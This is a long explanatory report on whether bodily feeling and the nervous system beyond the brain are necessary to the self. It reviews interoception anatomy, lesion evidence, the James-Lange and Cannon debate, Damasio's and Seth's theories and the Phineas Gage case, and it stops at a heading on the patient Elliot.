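# Whether the nervous system and bodily feeling are necessary parts of the self

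## The question, and what the words mean

Some neuroscientists and philosophers hold that emotion and the feeling of one's own body are part of the self, along with memory and reasoning. Others hold that who a person is depends on the brain alone, and that the rest of the body, however important, could in principle be replaced. The disagreement has practical consequences for the small number of people who arrange for brain-only preservation. After their legal death, an organisation stores the brain, usually still inside the head, in the hope that later medicine can revive it. Nothing below the neck is kept, so revival would require a new body, whether grown, built or simulated. The two views bear on whether the person who woke up in that body would be the person who died.

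That depends partly on what the discarded parts used to do.

### The nervous system, and how the body reaches the brain

Anatomists divide the nervous system into a central part, the brain and spinal cord, and a peripheral part, the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body. The spinal cord carries commands down to the muscles and sensation up to the brain, and it runs some reflexes by itself. Anatomists draw the line between cord and brain, partly by convention, at the bottom of the brainstem, the stalk on which the brain sits, where the fibres that control movement cross from one side to the other.

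The autonomic nervous system runs the heart, gut, sweat glands and other organs without deliberate control. Its sympathetic branch raises arousal, and its parasympathetic branch slows the heart and promotes digestion. The main parasympathetic nerve is the vagus, which leaves the skull directly and runs down to the heart, lungs, stomach, liver and much of the intestine. It does not pass through the spinal cord, so it still works after an injury that severs the cord at the neck. Most of its fibres carry signals towards the brain, although textbooks tend to present it as a nerve of control. Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, put the share at 80%. *Human organ donor-derived vagus nerve biopsies allow for well-preserved ultrastructure* gives an average of about 112,000 fibres at the neck, from seven samples. About 92,000 of these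 conduct slowly because they lack myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals.

The gut also has neurons of its own, the enteric nervous system. *How big is the little brain in the gut?* reports the first comprehensive count, an estimated 168 million in humans, or about as many as in the spinal cord. The researchers measured the density of neurons in human tissue and took the dimensions of the gut from earlier literature. Some sources still give higher figures, such as the 400 to 600 million in Hasler's *Gut consciousness* (2026). These neurons can coordinate waves of contraction even in a length of intestine cut off from both the brain and spinal cord. Hasler asks whether such a system might have a very simple experience of its own, which he considers testable but not established. He finds much better support for the view that the gut contributes to the one mind of the whole animal.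 Only this contribution has much bearing on personal survival, because on Hasler's account any separate experience in the gut would not be the person's.

Signals about the state of the body reach the brain through nerves and blood. Sensors in the organs respond to stretch, oxygen, acidity, nutrients, temperature and damage. Vagal fibres carry their signals to the nucleus tractus solitarius, a cluster of cells low in the brainstem, where the inputs form a rough map of the organs. Other fibres enter the spinal cord, and their signals travel up it. Singer and Damasio suggest that the vagus mostly carries signals about the organs' routine activity while the spinal route carries warnings such as pain, but they add that this division needs more research. *Neurophysiological dynamics of visceral signals in emotion, self and bodily consciousness* (Camara, Filippetti and Sel, 2025) describes how the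 signals then pass from the brainstem to the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain, and on to several regions of the cortex.

The blood carries hormones, such as the ghrelin that an empty stomach releases, and immune signals that can make a sick person withdraw from company and lose pleasure in things. A barrier in the vessel walls keeps many substances in the blood out of most brain tissue, but a few small regions lack it. One of them, the area postrema, detects toxins and can trigger vomiting. Another senses how salty the blood is, and the brain uses this signal to adjust the kidneys.

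Cutting any one pathway between body and brain does not stop all bodily signals. Someone with a severed spinal cord still receives them through the vagus nerve, and someone who lost both would still receive them through the blood. This complicates attempts to find out what a mind is like without bodily signals, because every living patient still has some.

Three regions of the brain recur in the debate. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, above the eye sockets. Some researchers include the orbitofrontal cortex, the surface directly over the eyes, while others use the name only for the tissue above that. The debate began with patients who had damage to the larger area. The amygdala is a small structure in each temporal lobe, behind the temples, that helps trigger fear and other emotional responses.

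The insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, receives signals from inside the body. *Development of interoception* describes it as the primary cortical hub for these signals, whereas *Beyond heartbeats* argues against treating it as a single centre, because many levels of the brain, from the brainstem upwards, process them. Singer and Damasio go further and place the foundation of the self in the brainstem. Their view and the insula-centred one make different predictions about a patient who has lost the insula.

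### Emotion, feeling and self

Everyday English uses "emotion" and "feeling" for the same thing. In this report, an emotion is a set of bodily and brain responses to something that matters to the organism, whether or not the organism feels them. A feeling is the conscious experience of an emotion or of the state of one's body. A driver who brakes for a child may have a pounding heart, which is part of the emotion, a moment before feeling afraid. Hunger, thirst and breathlessness are feelings of the body's condition and don't come from an emotion. Singer and Damasio treat them as more basic than fear or excitement, which they describe as patterned combinations of such bodily changes.

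Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, breathing, hunger and temperature. It need not be conscious, since the brainstem adjusts blood pressure all day without anyone noticing. Researchers disagree about how much the term covers. *Interpreting Anxiety Disorders From the Perspective of Interoceptive Computational Models* notes that researchers once used it only for sensation from the inner organs, and that many now include affectionate touch on the skin.

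"Self" also has more than one meaning. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) uses a scheme that separates the core self from the autobiographical self. The core self is the moment-to-moment sense of being a subject and an agent, such as the sense that these hands are mine and that I am moving them. The autobiographical self is what a person builds from memories and known traits. Someone with severe amnesia may have lost years of the autobiographical self and still have no doubt, when lifting a cup, that they are the one lifting it.

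A trait is a lasting disposition such as shyness, and a state is a passing condition such as a mood. Cicero made this distinction in 45 BCE, when he observed that being irascible is different from being angry. People who want to preserve a person mostly care about traits and long-term memories, and assume that states will keep coming and going. Some cases are hard to classify. A person born with a mildly overactive pancreas may become irritable whenever a meal is late, because their blood sugar drops. Friends might well call that irritability part of the person's character, even though a drug or a different pancreas could remove it.

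### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Writers who say that the self is "embodied" may mean any of the following.

1. A mind needs signals from the body in order to work normally.
2. There has to be some bodily feeling for there to be a self at all.
3. A particular person survives only if that person's own body survives.

Hardly anyone disputes that minds need bodily signals to work normally. When a thyroid gland stops producing its hormone, the patient often becomes depressed and forgetful, and typically reports feeling like himself again once tablets replace it. He can accept that his mind depends on the hormone without supposing that he died when the tablets took over from the gland. Similarly, a heart transplant recipient could not think for a minute without a heart, but nobody concludes that the operation killed one person and produced another. Both patients needed the organ's function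 but could do without the original organ.

The claim that a self requires bodily feeling is much more contentious. Singer and Damasio defend a version of it. They call feelings of the body's condition the "foundational substrate of subjectivity" and hold that perception, language and reasoning build on them. If they are right, a brain that woke with no feeling of a body would have no self, even if it had all the oxygen and sugar it needed. But their argument gives no reason why the body a person feels must be the one they were born with. A reader could accept all of it and still expect hunger from a new stomach to do as well as hunger from the old one.

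Only the claim about survival makes the original body necessary. Its clearest defenders are animalists, philosophers who think that each of us is a human animal and survives as long as that animal does. An animalist can reject the claim about feeling, since a human animal in a deep coma feels nothing and is still alive. A milder position is that certain parts of the body matter to certain people. A pianist might regard her hands and the nerves that serve them as part of who she is, and think that a version of her with other hands would be less fully her, or might not be her at all.

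The difference matters a great deal for a stored brain. If minds need only bodily signals, the revived brain needs a working body or a good imitation of one. If selves need bodily feeling, the imitation must also produce that feeling. In either case, the only reason to keep the old body is to learn how to build the new one. If survival requires the original body, brain-only preservation fails however good the replacement is. People on both sides of the preservation dispute sometimes mistake the extensive evidence that minds depend on bodily signals for evidence about survival.

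### Reasoning from brain damage

Much of the evidence comes from people with lesions, or areas of brain damage. If an ability depends on a part of the brain, destroying that part should impair the ability. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* illustrates this inference with the patient H.M. After surgeons removed much of the inner part of his temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus, he had severe difficulty remembering anything new, and researchers concluded that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring memories. A brain scan of a healthy person cannot show that an area is necessary for a task, because the area may be active even if the person could do the task equally well without it. Lesion evidence is stronger when it shows what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, in which damage in one place impairs ability A but not B, while damage elsewhere impairs B but not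 A.

Conversely, if a patient has lost a brain area but kept an ability, the remaining tissue is enough for that ability. Philippi and colleagues applied this reasoning to self-awareness, arguing that theories that place it in the insula or the neighbouring frontal areas predict clear disruption in a man who has lost those areas.

Most of the problems with lesion evidence arise because accident and disease determine where the damage occurs. Strokes follow the arteries rather than the borders between functional areas, so damage confined to the region of interest is rare, and some of the most influential patients are influential because their injuries were so unusual. Relying on one or two such cases can mislead. In a sample of 359 patients, *How distributed processing produces false negatives in voxel-based lesion-deficit analyses* found a highly significant link between difficulty in retrieving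 words and damage to either of two regions, one frontal and one temporal. Yet only 26% of the patients with substantial damage to the frontal region had the difficulty, as did 43% of those with damage to the temporal region. A conclusion based on a single patient from that sample would therefore have depended on which patient was studied.

Larger samples help, but they cannot separate regions that are always damaged together, as *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* points out. In *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014) showed that the standard statistical method puts functions in the wrong place for a related reason. The method treats each point in the brain as independent, but natural damage falls in patterns.

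For years, experimenters who removed the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys by suction found that the animals reacted abnormally to frightening things and struggled to relearn which object earned a reward after the rule had switched. This fitted what clinicians saw in people. But *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) reports that when Rudebeck and colleagues destroyed the same cortex with an injected toxin, which kills nerve cells but spares the fibres passing through to other areas, the monkeys relearned normally and showed ordinary fear. Both problems came back when the team used suction on a small strip chosen to cut those fibres, which indicated that the earlier results came from damage to the fibres rather than loss of the cortex. Monkeys with either kind of lesion still failed to value a food less after eating their fill of it, so the cortex itself did matter for that ability. No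 human patient's injury is as selective as the toxin, so a report that "the vmPFC" is needed for some ability may really be about the fibres that run beneath it.

Recovery makes it harder to tell whether a brain region is necessary. Zebra finches stop singing properly when researchers temporarily silence a small brain region called Nif. If the researchers destroy Nif for good, the song is also disrupted at first, but it returns within a day or two as activity in a connected region goes back to normal. Someone who tested the birds a week later would conclude that Nif had nothing to do with singing. Researchers usually test patients days, weeks or years after the injury, so an ability that seems preserved may have been lost and then recovered. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* raises the question of whether a region should still be called "necessary"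 if the surviving circuits learn to manage without it. For a person with a stored brain, the possibility of recovery is encouraging, since what matters is whether a self can eventually manage without the missing part.

The patient whom Philippi and colleagues examined fell ill as an adult, in 1980, after decades of bodily feeling and with a complete personality. If his self is intact, the lost brain areas are not needed to keep a self going, though they may have been needed to form one. People who store their brains are also adults with formed selves, so the relevant test for them is whether a self can keep going. But a theory of what selves are made of must also explain how they form.

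A brain lesion destroys part of the brain but leaves the rest of the body intact. A patient without an insula still has a beating heart and a working vagus nerve, and his brainstem still receives their signals. Lesion studies can therefore test whether the brain's systems for bodily feeling are needed for good judgement or for a sense of self. They provide very little evidence about whether the body sending those signals has to be the original one.

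## The theory that feeling the body is part of reasoning and of the self

The American psychologist William James gave the theory its first well-known form in 1884. In *What is an Emotion?*, he argued that the sight of a bear directly sets off trembling and running, and that fear is the person's sensing of those bodily changes as they happen. This reverses the common-sense order, in which the person feels afraid and therefore runs. James used the word "emotion" to mean the conscious feeling. The Danish physician Carl Lange published much the same idea at about the same time, though he traced feelings to the blood vessels alone.

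James asked his readers to imagine rage without the flushed face, the clenched teeth and the heaving chest. He thought that only a cold judgement that somebody deserved punishment would remain. He limited the claim to emotions with an obvious bodily side and set aside quieter pleasures such as solving a problem. He also admitted that some people tried the exercise and reported a different result. The exercise is weak evidence in any case, because even if rage and its bodily sensations always occur together in experience, that doesn't show which produces the other.

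James said he would be proved wrong by a patient who had lost all bodily sensation, inside and out, and still had strong emotions. The German physician Adolf Strümpell had seen something close to this in a 15-year-old shoemaker's apprentice, who had no sensation except through one eye and one ear. The boy seemed ashamed when he soiled his bed, and he seemed to grieve when a favourite dish arrived that he could no longer taste. When James wrote to him, Strümpell added that the boy got angry, quarrelled with the hospital attendants and feared punishment. James fairly answered that Strümpell might have seen only the outward signs, since nobody had asked the boy whether these states felt as they used to, but James still had no case that supported his theory.

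### Cannon's objections

Walter Cannon, a physiologist at Harvard, did more than anyone to get the theory dropped from textbooks. In *The James-Lange Theory of Emotions*, Cannon (1927) raised five objections, some of which have held up better than others.

Cannon began with experiments on animals. Charles Sherrington had cut the spinal cord and vagus nerves of dogs, so that no nerve signals from the heart, lungs or stomach reached the brain. One of these dogs still showed anger, joy, disgust and fear as plainly as before. Cannon's team removed the whole sympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system from cats, which still hissed and bared their teeth at a barking dog, although their fur no longer stood on end. James's defenders replied that behaviour doesn't reveal feeling, and Cannon conceded that nobody could tell whether the animals felt anything. The reply is stronger than he allowed,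 because on James's account the perception triggers the behaviour directly, so James could expect a dog to growl without feeling angry. Both experiments also left some signals from the body intact, since the cats kept their vagus nerves and Sherrington's dogs still had hormones in their blood and sensation from the head.

Cannon also argued that the organs respond too uniformly to distinguish one feeling from another. Fear and rage both speed up the heart, raise blood sugar and halt digestion. So does suffocation, and fever and cold produce most of the same changes, yet a fever doesn't feel like fear. The psychologist J. R. Angell had suggested that the muscles supply the difference. More recent defenders cite a 2010 review by Sylvia Kreibig, which found characteristic bodily patterns for a number of emotions. In *More on James and the Physical Basis of Emotion*, Reisenzein and Stephan (2014)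 answer that these patterns are averages across groups, and that within one person the link between bodily changes and feeling is usually weak. They add that disgust at contamination and disgust at mutilation seem to go with different bodily patterns, though the emotion is presumably the same.

Cannon was largely wrong about the nerves. He thought the organs were too insensitive to contribute much to feeling, because surgeons could cut or burn a conscious patient's gut without causing discomfort. He also believed that the nerves serving the organs might have only a tenth as many sensory fibres as outgoing ones, a figure he took from a study of nerves to the pelvis. The proportions are nearly the reverse in the vagus, going by the 80% figure from Singer and Damasio. The gut can also send signals about stretching or toxins, even though cutting it causes no discomfort.

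The objection about speed has held up better. Smooth muscle, found in the gut and blood vessels, takes between a quarter of a second and nearly a second to begin responding. Sweat glands take about three seconds and stomach glands about six minutes. Yet people who looked at pictures of men and women often reacted emotionally within 0.8 seconds. Reisenzein and Stephan agree that most bodily responses start too late to explain the feeling. A slow response could still strengthen or prolong a feeling that began without it, but James claimed more than that. The other possible reply is that the brain can sense a bodily change before it happens.

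Finally, Cannon pointed to injections of adrenaline, which reproduce many of the bodily changes of strong emotion. The Spanish physician Gregorio Marañón injected many people, who reported palpitations, trembling and a tight throat. Some said they felt "as if afraid" or "as if awaiting a great joy" without really feeling either. A smaller number felt real sorrow and wept, in some cases only after Marañón had talked with them about their sick children or dead parents. The psychologists James Laird and Katherine Lacasse, who defend James's theory, think it would be surprising for anyone to react this way if the theory were entirely wrong. Reisenzein and Stephan point out that the most common feeling in such experiments was anxiety, mostly in anxious people or alarming surroundings. They suspect that these people noticed the symptoms, interpreted them as a threat and became frightened in the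 ordinary way. On either view, arousal from an injection is not enough to produce an emotion in most people.

Cannon proposed that feelings arise in and around the thalamus, and that the thalamus signals the body and the cortex at almost the same time. Cats without a cortex showed intense fury, which subsided only when experimenters removed the lower rear part of the thalamic region. The neurologist Henry Head had described patients with damage to one side of the thalamus. On the affected side of the body, pinpricks distressed them more, warmth gave them more pleasure, and some found hymns unbearable. Cannon argued that the heart and stomach can't respond on one side only, so the extra feeling had to come from the brain. But many of Head's examples were sensations on the skin, which differ from emotions such as grief or rage.

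James's and Cannon's theories have more in common than the dispute suggests. Reisenzein and Stephan call Cannon's a centralised version of James's, because the same brain activity that drives the bodily response also produces the feeling. James had considered this possibility in a footnote, asking whether people sense bodily changes after they occur, through nerves returning from the organs, or beforehand, through the outgoing commands. He thought the evidence favoured the returning nerves and called the question too minute to discuss, but it is the main question in deciding whether the body is necessary.

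Reisenzein and Stephan also reject James's theory because it doesn't explain what makes some bodily sensations emotional and others not. A racing heart is part of fear, but after a run it isn't emotional, and neither James nor his followers have found a convincing difference between the two cases. Reisenzein and Stephan then ask the reader to imagine a child whose fear rises and falls as a wasp hovers nearer and farther. If James is right, the child's blood pressure and sweating must rise and fall in the same pattern, slightly before the fear does. They doubt that the body can change so quickly, but as far as they knew, nobody had tested it.

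### How a bodily state could guide a decision

In the 1990s Antonio Damasio, a Portuguese-born neurologist then at the University of Iowa, revived the body's role to explain why patients with damage to the vmPFC, such as the man known as Elliot, made ruinous choices about work, money and friends. Their intelligence, memory and language tested as normal, but they showed and felt less emotion than before. In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) reasoned that the loss of emotion was probably part of the cause, since nothing else seemed to account for the bad decisions. That is a reasonable guess, but the injury could have caused both the loss of emotion and the bad decisions without one causing the other.

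A somatic marker is a bodily signal, or the brain's copy of one, that marks an option as good or bad based on past experience.

1. When a situation turns out well or badly, the vmPFC records a link between that kind of situation and the bodily state that went with it. It stores the means of bringing the state back, and other parts of the brain store the facts.
2. Later, a similar option comes to mind together with images of what might follow. At almost the same moment the vmPFC acts on the amygdala and other structures to recreate a rough version of the old state.
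3. The insula and other areas of cortex that map the body register that state, or a copy of it.
4. The brain now has the imagined outcome and the bodily state active together, and the state marks the outcome as good or bad. If the person is aware of this, it works as an alarm or an incentive. If not, it still biases the choice, perhaps through chemicals such as dopamine.
5. Poor options drop out early, and the person reasons about the few that are left.

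Markers can also strengthen attention and working memory, so the person keeps the important facts in mind for longer. Without markers, the options look nearly equal, and the person must either work through every combination of choice and consequence, which is slow and leads to errors, or choose at random. Damasio thought that gut feelings narrow the problem enough for a person to analyze it, but that they should not replace the analysis.

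Suppose Maria's cousin asks her for a £3,000 loan to start a business. Two years ago she lent him a smaller sum and spent months asking for it back, with a knot in her stomach each time. She could now lend him the full amount, lend him part of it, help him with his business plan, or refuse. When she pictures sending the full amount, she remembers the last loan, and her vmPFC triggers the bodily state that went with it.

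If the body loop operates, Maria's brain sends commands to her organs that tighten her stomach and speed up her heart. The vagus nerve and spinal cord carry signals about these changes back to the brain. She may notice a sinking feeling, or she may just lose interest in lending him so much. She stops considering the full loan and weighs the other three options.

The as-if loop bypasses the body. Her vmPFC signals directly to the insula and neighbouring cortex, which take on the pattern that a knotted stomach would have produced. She still rules out the full loan, presumably sooner, because no signal has to travel to the gut and back. With either loop, the marker can mislead her. If her cousin has since become careful with money, the memory of a bad experience is putting her off a sound loan.

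Damasio thinks that the body loop came first, both in evolution and in each person's development, but that people may now use the as-if loop more. The as-if loop deals with Cannon's objection about speed and explains how feelings could continue without signals from the organs. By proposing it, Damasio also concedes much of Cannon's case, since the immediate source of a feeling can then lie entirely inside the brain. He still calls a marker produced this way "somatic" because it represents a state of the body, even though it didn't start there.

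### From maps of the body to a self

The somatic marker hypothesis assumes a conscious self, which Damasio tried to explain in *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999). He describes the self as built in layers. The lowest layer is the protoself, the brain's constantly updated map of the body's internal condition. It helps keep the organism alive, and in the 1999 version of the theory the organism is not aware of it.

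In Damasio's theory, a core self arises when something changes the protoself, the brain's map of the body. When a man picks up a hot cup, his brain represents the cup, the change in his body, and the fact that the cup caused the change. Damasio holds that representing this relation gives the man the sense that the heat is happening to him. The core self lasts a moment and begins again with the next object. The autobiographical self draws on memories of many such moments. Each layer depends on the one below it, so losing the protoself would mean losing the other two. In *Self Comes to Mind* (2010), Damasio revised his account of the protoself, locating it mainly in the brainstem and proposing that it already produces simple feelings of being alive.

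Damasio treats the body, rather than something like sight or memory, as the basis of the self because the body stays within narrow limits while nearly everything else in experience changes. This gives the brain a constant point of reference. That explains why a map of the body would make a good basis for a self, but it doesn't show that nothing else could serve.

Damasio's more recent work, much of it with the neuroscientist Hanna Damasio, goes further. In *Feelings are the source of consciousness* (2023), they proposed that a continuous flow of homeostatic feelings ties each mind to its own organism. Homeostasis keeps a body's temperature, oxygen, salt and so on within the range that life requires. The Damasios count hunger and other feelings of the body's condition as homeostatic feelings, along with the faint background sense of breathing or warmth. Their *Homeostatic Feelings and the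 Emergence of Consciousness* (2024) describes three processes that together make a mammal conscious and give it its own point of view: feeling its internal state, forming images of the world from its own position, and combining the two.

They also think that a nervous system can't do this by itself. According to Damasio and Damasio (2024), in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, a feeling results from interaction between the nerves that sense the interior and the living tissue around them. Chemicals in the tissue can affect these mostly uninsulated nerves along their length, and chemicals in the blood can reach some of the brain regions that receive their signals, so activity in the nerves and activity in the body mix. The nervous system also acts on the body it senses. After an injury, for example, it can both produce the pain and release chemicals that reduce it. It can't change a tree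 that the person is looking at in this way. Singer and Damasio add that the electric fields of tightly packed fibres may influence neighbouring fibres, though they say that researchers have yet to confirm this in the nerves that sense the body's interior.

The anatomy is real, but the argument is weak where it moves from anatomy to consciousness. Neurons in the gut wall are also uninsulated and surrounded by living tissue, yet hardly anyone believes that they feel hunger by themselves. So the mixing of neurons and tissue can't be sufficient, and the Damasios need the other part of their theory, a brain that maps what is going on. The same anatomy can also be described without mentioning feelings. According to the review *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux traces similar loops between the organs and the brain and gives feelings no part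 in them.

In Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), an interview about his new book, Damasio bases much of his confidence on patients. He says that every patient with a complete loss of consciousness whom he and his colleagues investigated had damage to the brainstem, and that even very large injuries to the cortex don't have the same effect. His theory predicts this, because signals from the organs arrive in the brainstem. But the brainstem also contains the systems that keep the rest of the brain awake, so an injury there could end consciousness by shutting them down, whether or not consciousness is made of bodily feeling. *When does consciousness arise?* (2026) nonetheless builds on the idea. It treats consciousness as emerging early and depending on the upper brainstem, and suggests that bodily and neural signals also mix in the periaqueductal grey, a region there involved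 in pain and defence.

This later theory is harder to combine with the as-if loop. If a basic feeling needs actual contact between nerves and living tissue, a copy made in the cortex might revive an old feeling but could hardly produce new ones. A replacement body grown from living cells would supply this contact, but the theory may rule out a simulated body, which might not.

### The self as a prediction about the body

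Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point, the idea that the brain perceives by guessing. On this view, the brain predicts the signals it is about to receive and corrects the prediction when the signals differ, and the person experiences the brain's current best guess. *Interoceptive inference, emotion, and the embodied self* (2013) applies this idea to signals from inside the body and proposes that a feeling is the brain's best guess about what is causing them. The guess takes the situation into account, which would explain why a racing heart feels like fear beside a bear and like exertion on a running track, a difference James could not explain well.

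The brain also uses predictions about the world to perceive what is there, such as a chair, but it uses predictions about the body mainly to regulate it. It has little use for an exact reading of blood pressure, but it has to keep blood pressure within limits. So it predicts a healthy value and then makes the prediction come true by changing the heart rate or prompting the person to find water. In *Being You* (2021), Seth argues that the deepest layer of the self is the experience that accompanies this regulation. He thinks people feel themselves to be the same from day to day partly because the brain keeps predicting a stable body and bringing one about. In his account, memory, social identity and the sense of agency are built on this layer.

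*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) goes further, arguing that consciousness depends on being alive. Seth argues that regulation in a living thing extends from the brain's predictions down to the metabolism of single cells, which must constantly rebuild themselves. He therefore doubts that computation alone would be enough for consciousness, even in a close copy of the brain's circuits. He presents this as a position worth taking seriously, not as a proven result. Damasio puts most weight on the signals that rise from the body, while Seth puts most on the brain's predictions about those signals. On Seth's view, a brain in a new body would begin with predictions suited to the old one and would have to revise them.

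Seth's account is also hard to test because it can fit opposite results. If a person has a strong feeling but little bodily signal, researchers can attribute the feeling to a strong prediction. If the feeling is weak but the signal is strong, they can conclude that the brain gave the signal little weight. To rule out either explanation, they would need to measure the strength of the prediction and the weight given to the signal separately from the feeling.

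### Whether evidence could count against it

The somatic marker hypothesis is also hard to refute with experiments on the body alone. If blocking signals from the body makes people decide badly, the hypothesis explains this by the loss of the body loop, and if they decide as well as before, it explains this by the as-if loop, in which the brain simulates bodily states. Experiments on the brain can challenge the hypothesis, because it rules out good judgement under uncertainty in someone whose brain can no longer represent bodily states at all. But a patient who has lost one of the brain's maps of the body usually keeps another, and Damasio also allows a marker to act through dopamine without any conscious feeling.

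If people use the as-if loop more than the body loop, many ordinary decisions need only the vmPFC, the insula and what the person learned earlier from a working body, all of which a well-preserved brain would still contain. That would weaken the hypothesis as evidence that we reason with the whole body, which is how people often cite it. Damasio held that a brain kept alive in a vat would need imitation bodily signals to have a normal mind, and he does not conclude that a brain could do without a body permanently.

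Part of the difficulty is that the hypothesis has many versions. Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, count at least 38 in the writings of Damasio and his colleagues. The versions differ on whether markers are necessary for a decision or only help with it, and on whether they make decisions faster, better or both. Some passages describe patients without markers as slow, and others as impulsive. The versions also differ on when a marker acts. It might alert someone that there is a decision to make, help to produce options, bring their consequences to mind, rank the options, or motivate the person to act on the choice.

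Linquist and Bartol illustrate the earliest of these stages with a girl whose mother scolds her for chasing a ball into the road. The next time the ball rolls away, a jolt of unease interrupts the game and she starts to think about traffic. The marker makes her notice that she needs to decide something, and she then decides by ordinary reasoning. Linquist and Bartol argue that Damasio's own evidence fits this role, or the final push to act, better than it fits the weighing of options, which is the role the hypothesis is famous for. If they are right, someone without markers could still reason well about a choice once another person had pointed it out. They also cite the philosopher Giovanna Colombetti, who found that the evidence does not support the more specific claim that markers let people see past immediate consequences, and that the general claim "is hard to disprove" in the laboratory.

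A rival theory explains much of the same behaviour without routing signals through the body. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) defines emotions as states produced by rewards and punishers, which are things an animal will work to get or avoid. The emotion depends on what happens to the reward or punisher. Receiving a reward produces pleasure, and losing one produces anger if the animal can do something about it and sadness if it can't. A punisher produces fear, and removing it produces relief. Rolls estimates that there are about 100 unlearned rewards and punishers, such as sweet tastes and pain, each specified by different genes. Combinations of these, along with whatever people learn to associate with them, produce the whole range of emotion.

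On this theory, the orbitofrontal cortex computes how rewarding something is, and the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, learns which action will obtain it. Maria turns down the full loan because her orbitofrontal cortex now assigns it a low value. Her stomach may tighten as well, but that is a by-product, and her brain doesn't need it to make the decision. Rolls argues that automatic responses of this kind are a poor model of emotion. A bell can make a dog salivate with no emotional state in between, and people with damage to the amygdala may lose some learned bodily responses while their feelings hardly change. He thinks the emotional state matters when an animal is working towards a goal, but much less once the action has become a habit.

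Damasio and Rolls therefore both predict that a patient with brain damage above the eye sockets will make bad decisions, so such patients can't show which of them is right. The sweating that experimenters later recorded before risky choices in a card game can't settle it either, because it could be a cause of the choice or a side effect. A better test would block the bodily response, or the brain's map of it, without disrupting the calculation of value.

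Rolls's theory also has limits. It explains what emotions are for and how they steer behaviour, but it relies on a separate theory to explain conscious feeling. In that theory, consciousness comes from the capacity to have thoughts about one's own thoughts. The body still matters in Rolls's account of emotion, even though it implies that a brain could be afraid without a racing heart. Many of the unlearned rewards and punishers on which everything else builds are bodily, and food is a reward only while the animal is hungry.

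## Case reports of people changed by frontal brain damage

### Phineas Gage

On 13 September 1848, an explosion at a railway cutting in Cavendish, Vermont, drove an iron bar through the head of Phineas Gage, the 25-year-old foreman. He had been using the bar to pack blasting powder into a hole in the rock. The bar, which was three feet seven inches long and weighed over thirteen pounds, went in through his left cheek and came out through the top of his skull. Gage spoke within minutes, and an hour later he climbed a long flight of stairs with a little help. John Harlow, the local doctor who treated him, gave the fullest account in *Recovery from the passage of an iron bar through the head*, a talk to the Massachusetts Medical Society in 1868.

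Within a month Gage could explain how the accident had happened and at what time of day. In October 1848 Harlow noted that Gage remembered events before and after the injury correctly, but called him "exceedingly capricious and childish". In November Gage went shopping and paid with his usual accuracy, though he didn't seem to care what things cost. The following spring he asked for his old job back. The contractors had considered him their most capable foreman, but refused because his mind had changed so much. His friends said he was "no longer Gage". Harlow found him "fitful, irreverent" and at times grossly profane. He resented advice that conflicted with his wishes, and he kept making plans and dropping them.

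Nearly everything known about Gage's changed character comes from that one short description. Harlow published it twenty years after the accident and didn't say how long the behaviour lasted. He learned about Gage's final years by writing to Gage's mother, after Gage had died and been buried without an autopsy. Harlow's wording was also influenced by phrenology, the doctrine that separate organs in the brain produce separate faculties. He wrote that Gage had lost the balance between his "intellectual faculties and animal propensities". Before 1868, most American doctors believed that Gage was mentally intact, according to Barker (1995) in *Phineas among the phrenologists*, and opponents of phrenology used the case as evidence against it.

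Later writers filled gaps in the record of Gage's life, often inaccurately. The British Psychological Society's *What the textbooks don't tell you about Phineas Gage* reports that the psychologist Richard Griggs checked 23 recent textbooks and found distortions, omissions or errors about Gage in most of them. Damasio's retelling in *Descartes' Error* (1994) has some too. He describes Gage as quitting or losing one job after another from early on, and quotes Harlow's remark that Gage was "always finding something which did not suit him". In Harlow's report, that remark describes only the last months of Gage's life, after he had begun to have epileptic seizures.

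The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan has spent years checking the story against other documents. In *The Phineas Gage story*, on the University of Akron's website, he writes that Gage worked for a year and a half in a livery stable in New Hampshire and then drove stagecoaches in Chile for nearly seven years. *Psychosocial Adaptation*, on the same site, cites an advertisement for the route between Valparaíso and Santiago, a 110-mile journey that began at four in the morning and took 13 hours. Gage would have had to load the luggage, collect fares, control six horses, and look after passengers whose language he had to learn. Macmillan's collaborator Matthew Lena found a remark by Henry Trevitt, a doctor who had lived in Valparaíso in 1858 and 1859. Trevitt said he knew Gage well and that Gage had "no impairment whatever" of his mental faculties.

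This evidence also has gaps. Macmillan admits that nobody knows how well Gage did his work. Trevitt's comment survives only as one sentence that another doctor wrote down, and it may mean only that Gage talked sensibly. A note apparently in Gage's hand, dated August 1854, conflicts with Harlow's statement that he left for Chile in 1852. If Gage was still in New England in 1854, he spent about five years in Chile rather than seven. But even five years at such a job is hard to reconcile with the story that he could never hold one again. There is good evidence that Gage changed, because the contractors refused to take him back, and that he later recovered at least part of what he had lost, because he worked in Chile for years.

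Macmillan thinks the routine of the job helped. He cites a woman with severe damage to both frontal lobes who behaved without inhibition for ten years, until a companion wrote out her daily tasks in a fixed order. She remained childish and forgetful, but she became able to look after herself, keep house and shop. Working to a coach timetable may have helped Gage in a similar way, since he knew in advance what he had to do next. Gage may also have had less brain damage than Damasio assumed. Damasio placed the damage in the vmPFC, possibly on both sides. In 2004, Peter Ratiu and Ion-Florin Talos used a scan of Gage's actual skull to reconstruct the bar's path and concluded that it had damaged only the left frontal lobe.

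Gage is a poor example of someone who made bad decisions because he felt too little. Harlow wrote that Gage had "the animal passions of a strong man" and noted his new fondness for children, horses and dogs, and didn't describe him as emotionally flat. Damasio thinks Gage's feelings were probably impaired, partly because he swore and displayed his injury without apparent embarrassment, but concedes that this is uncertain from the record.

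### Elliot

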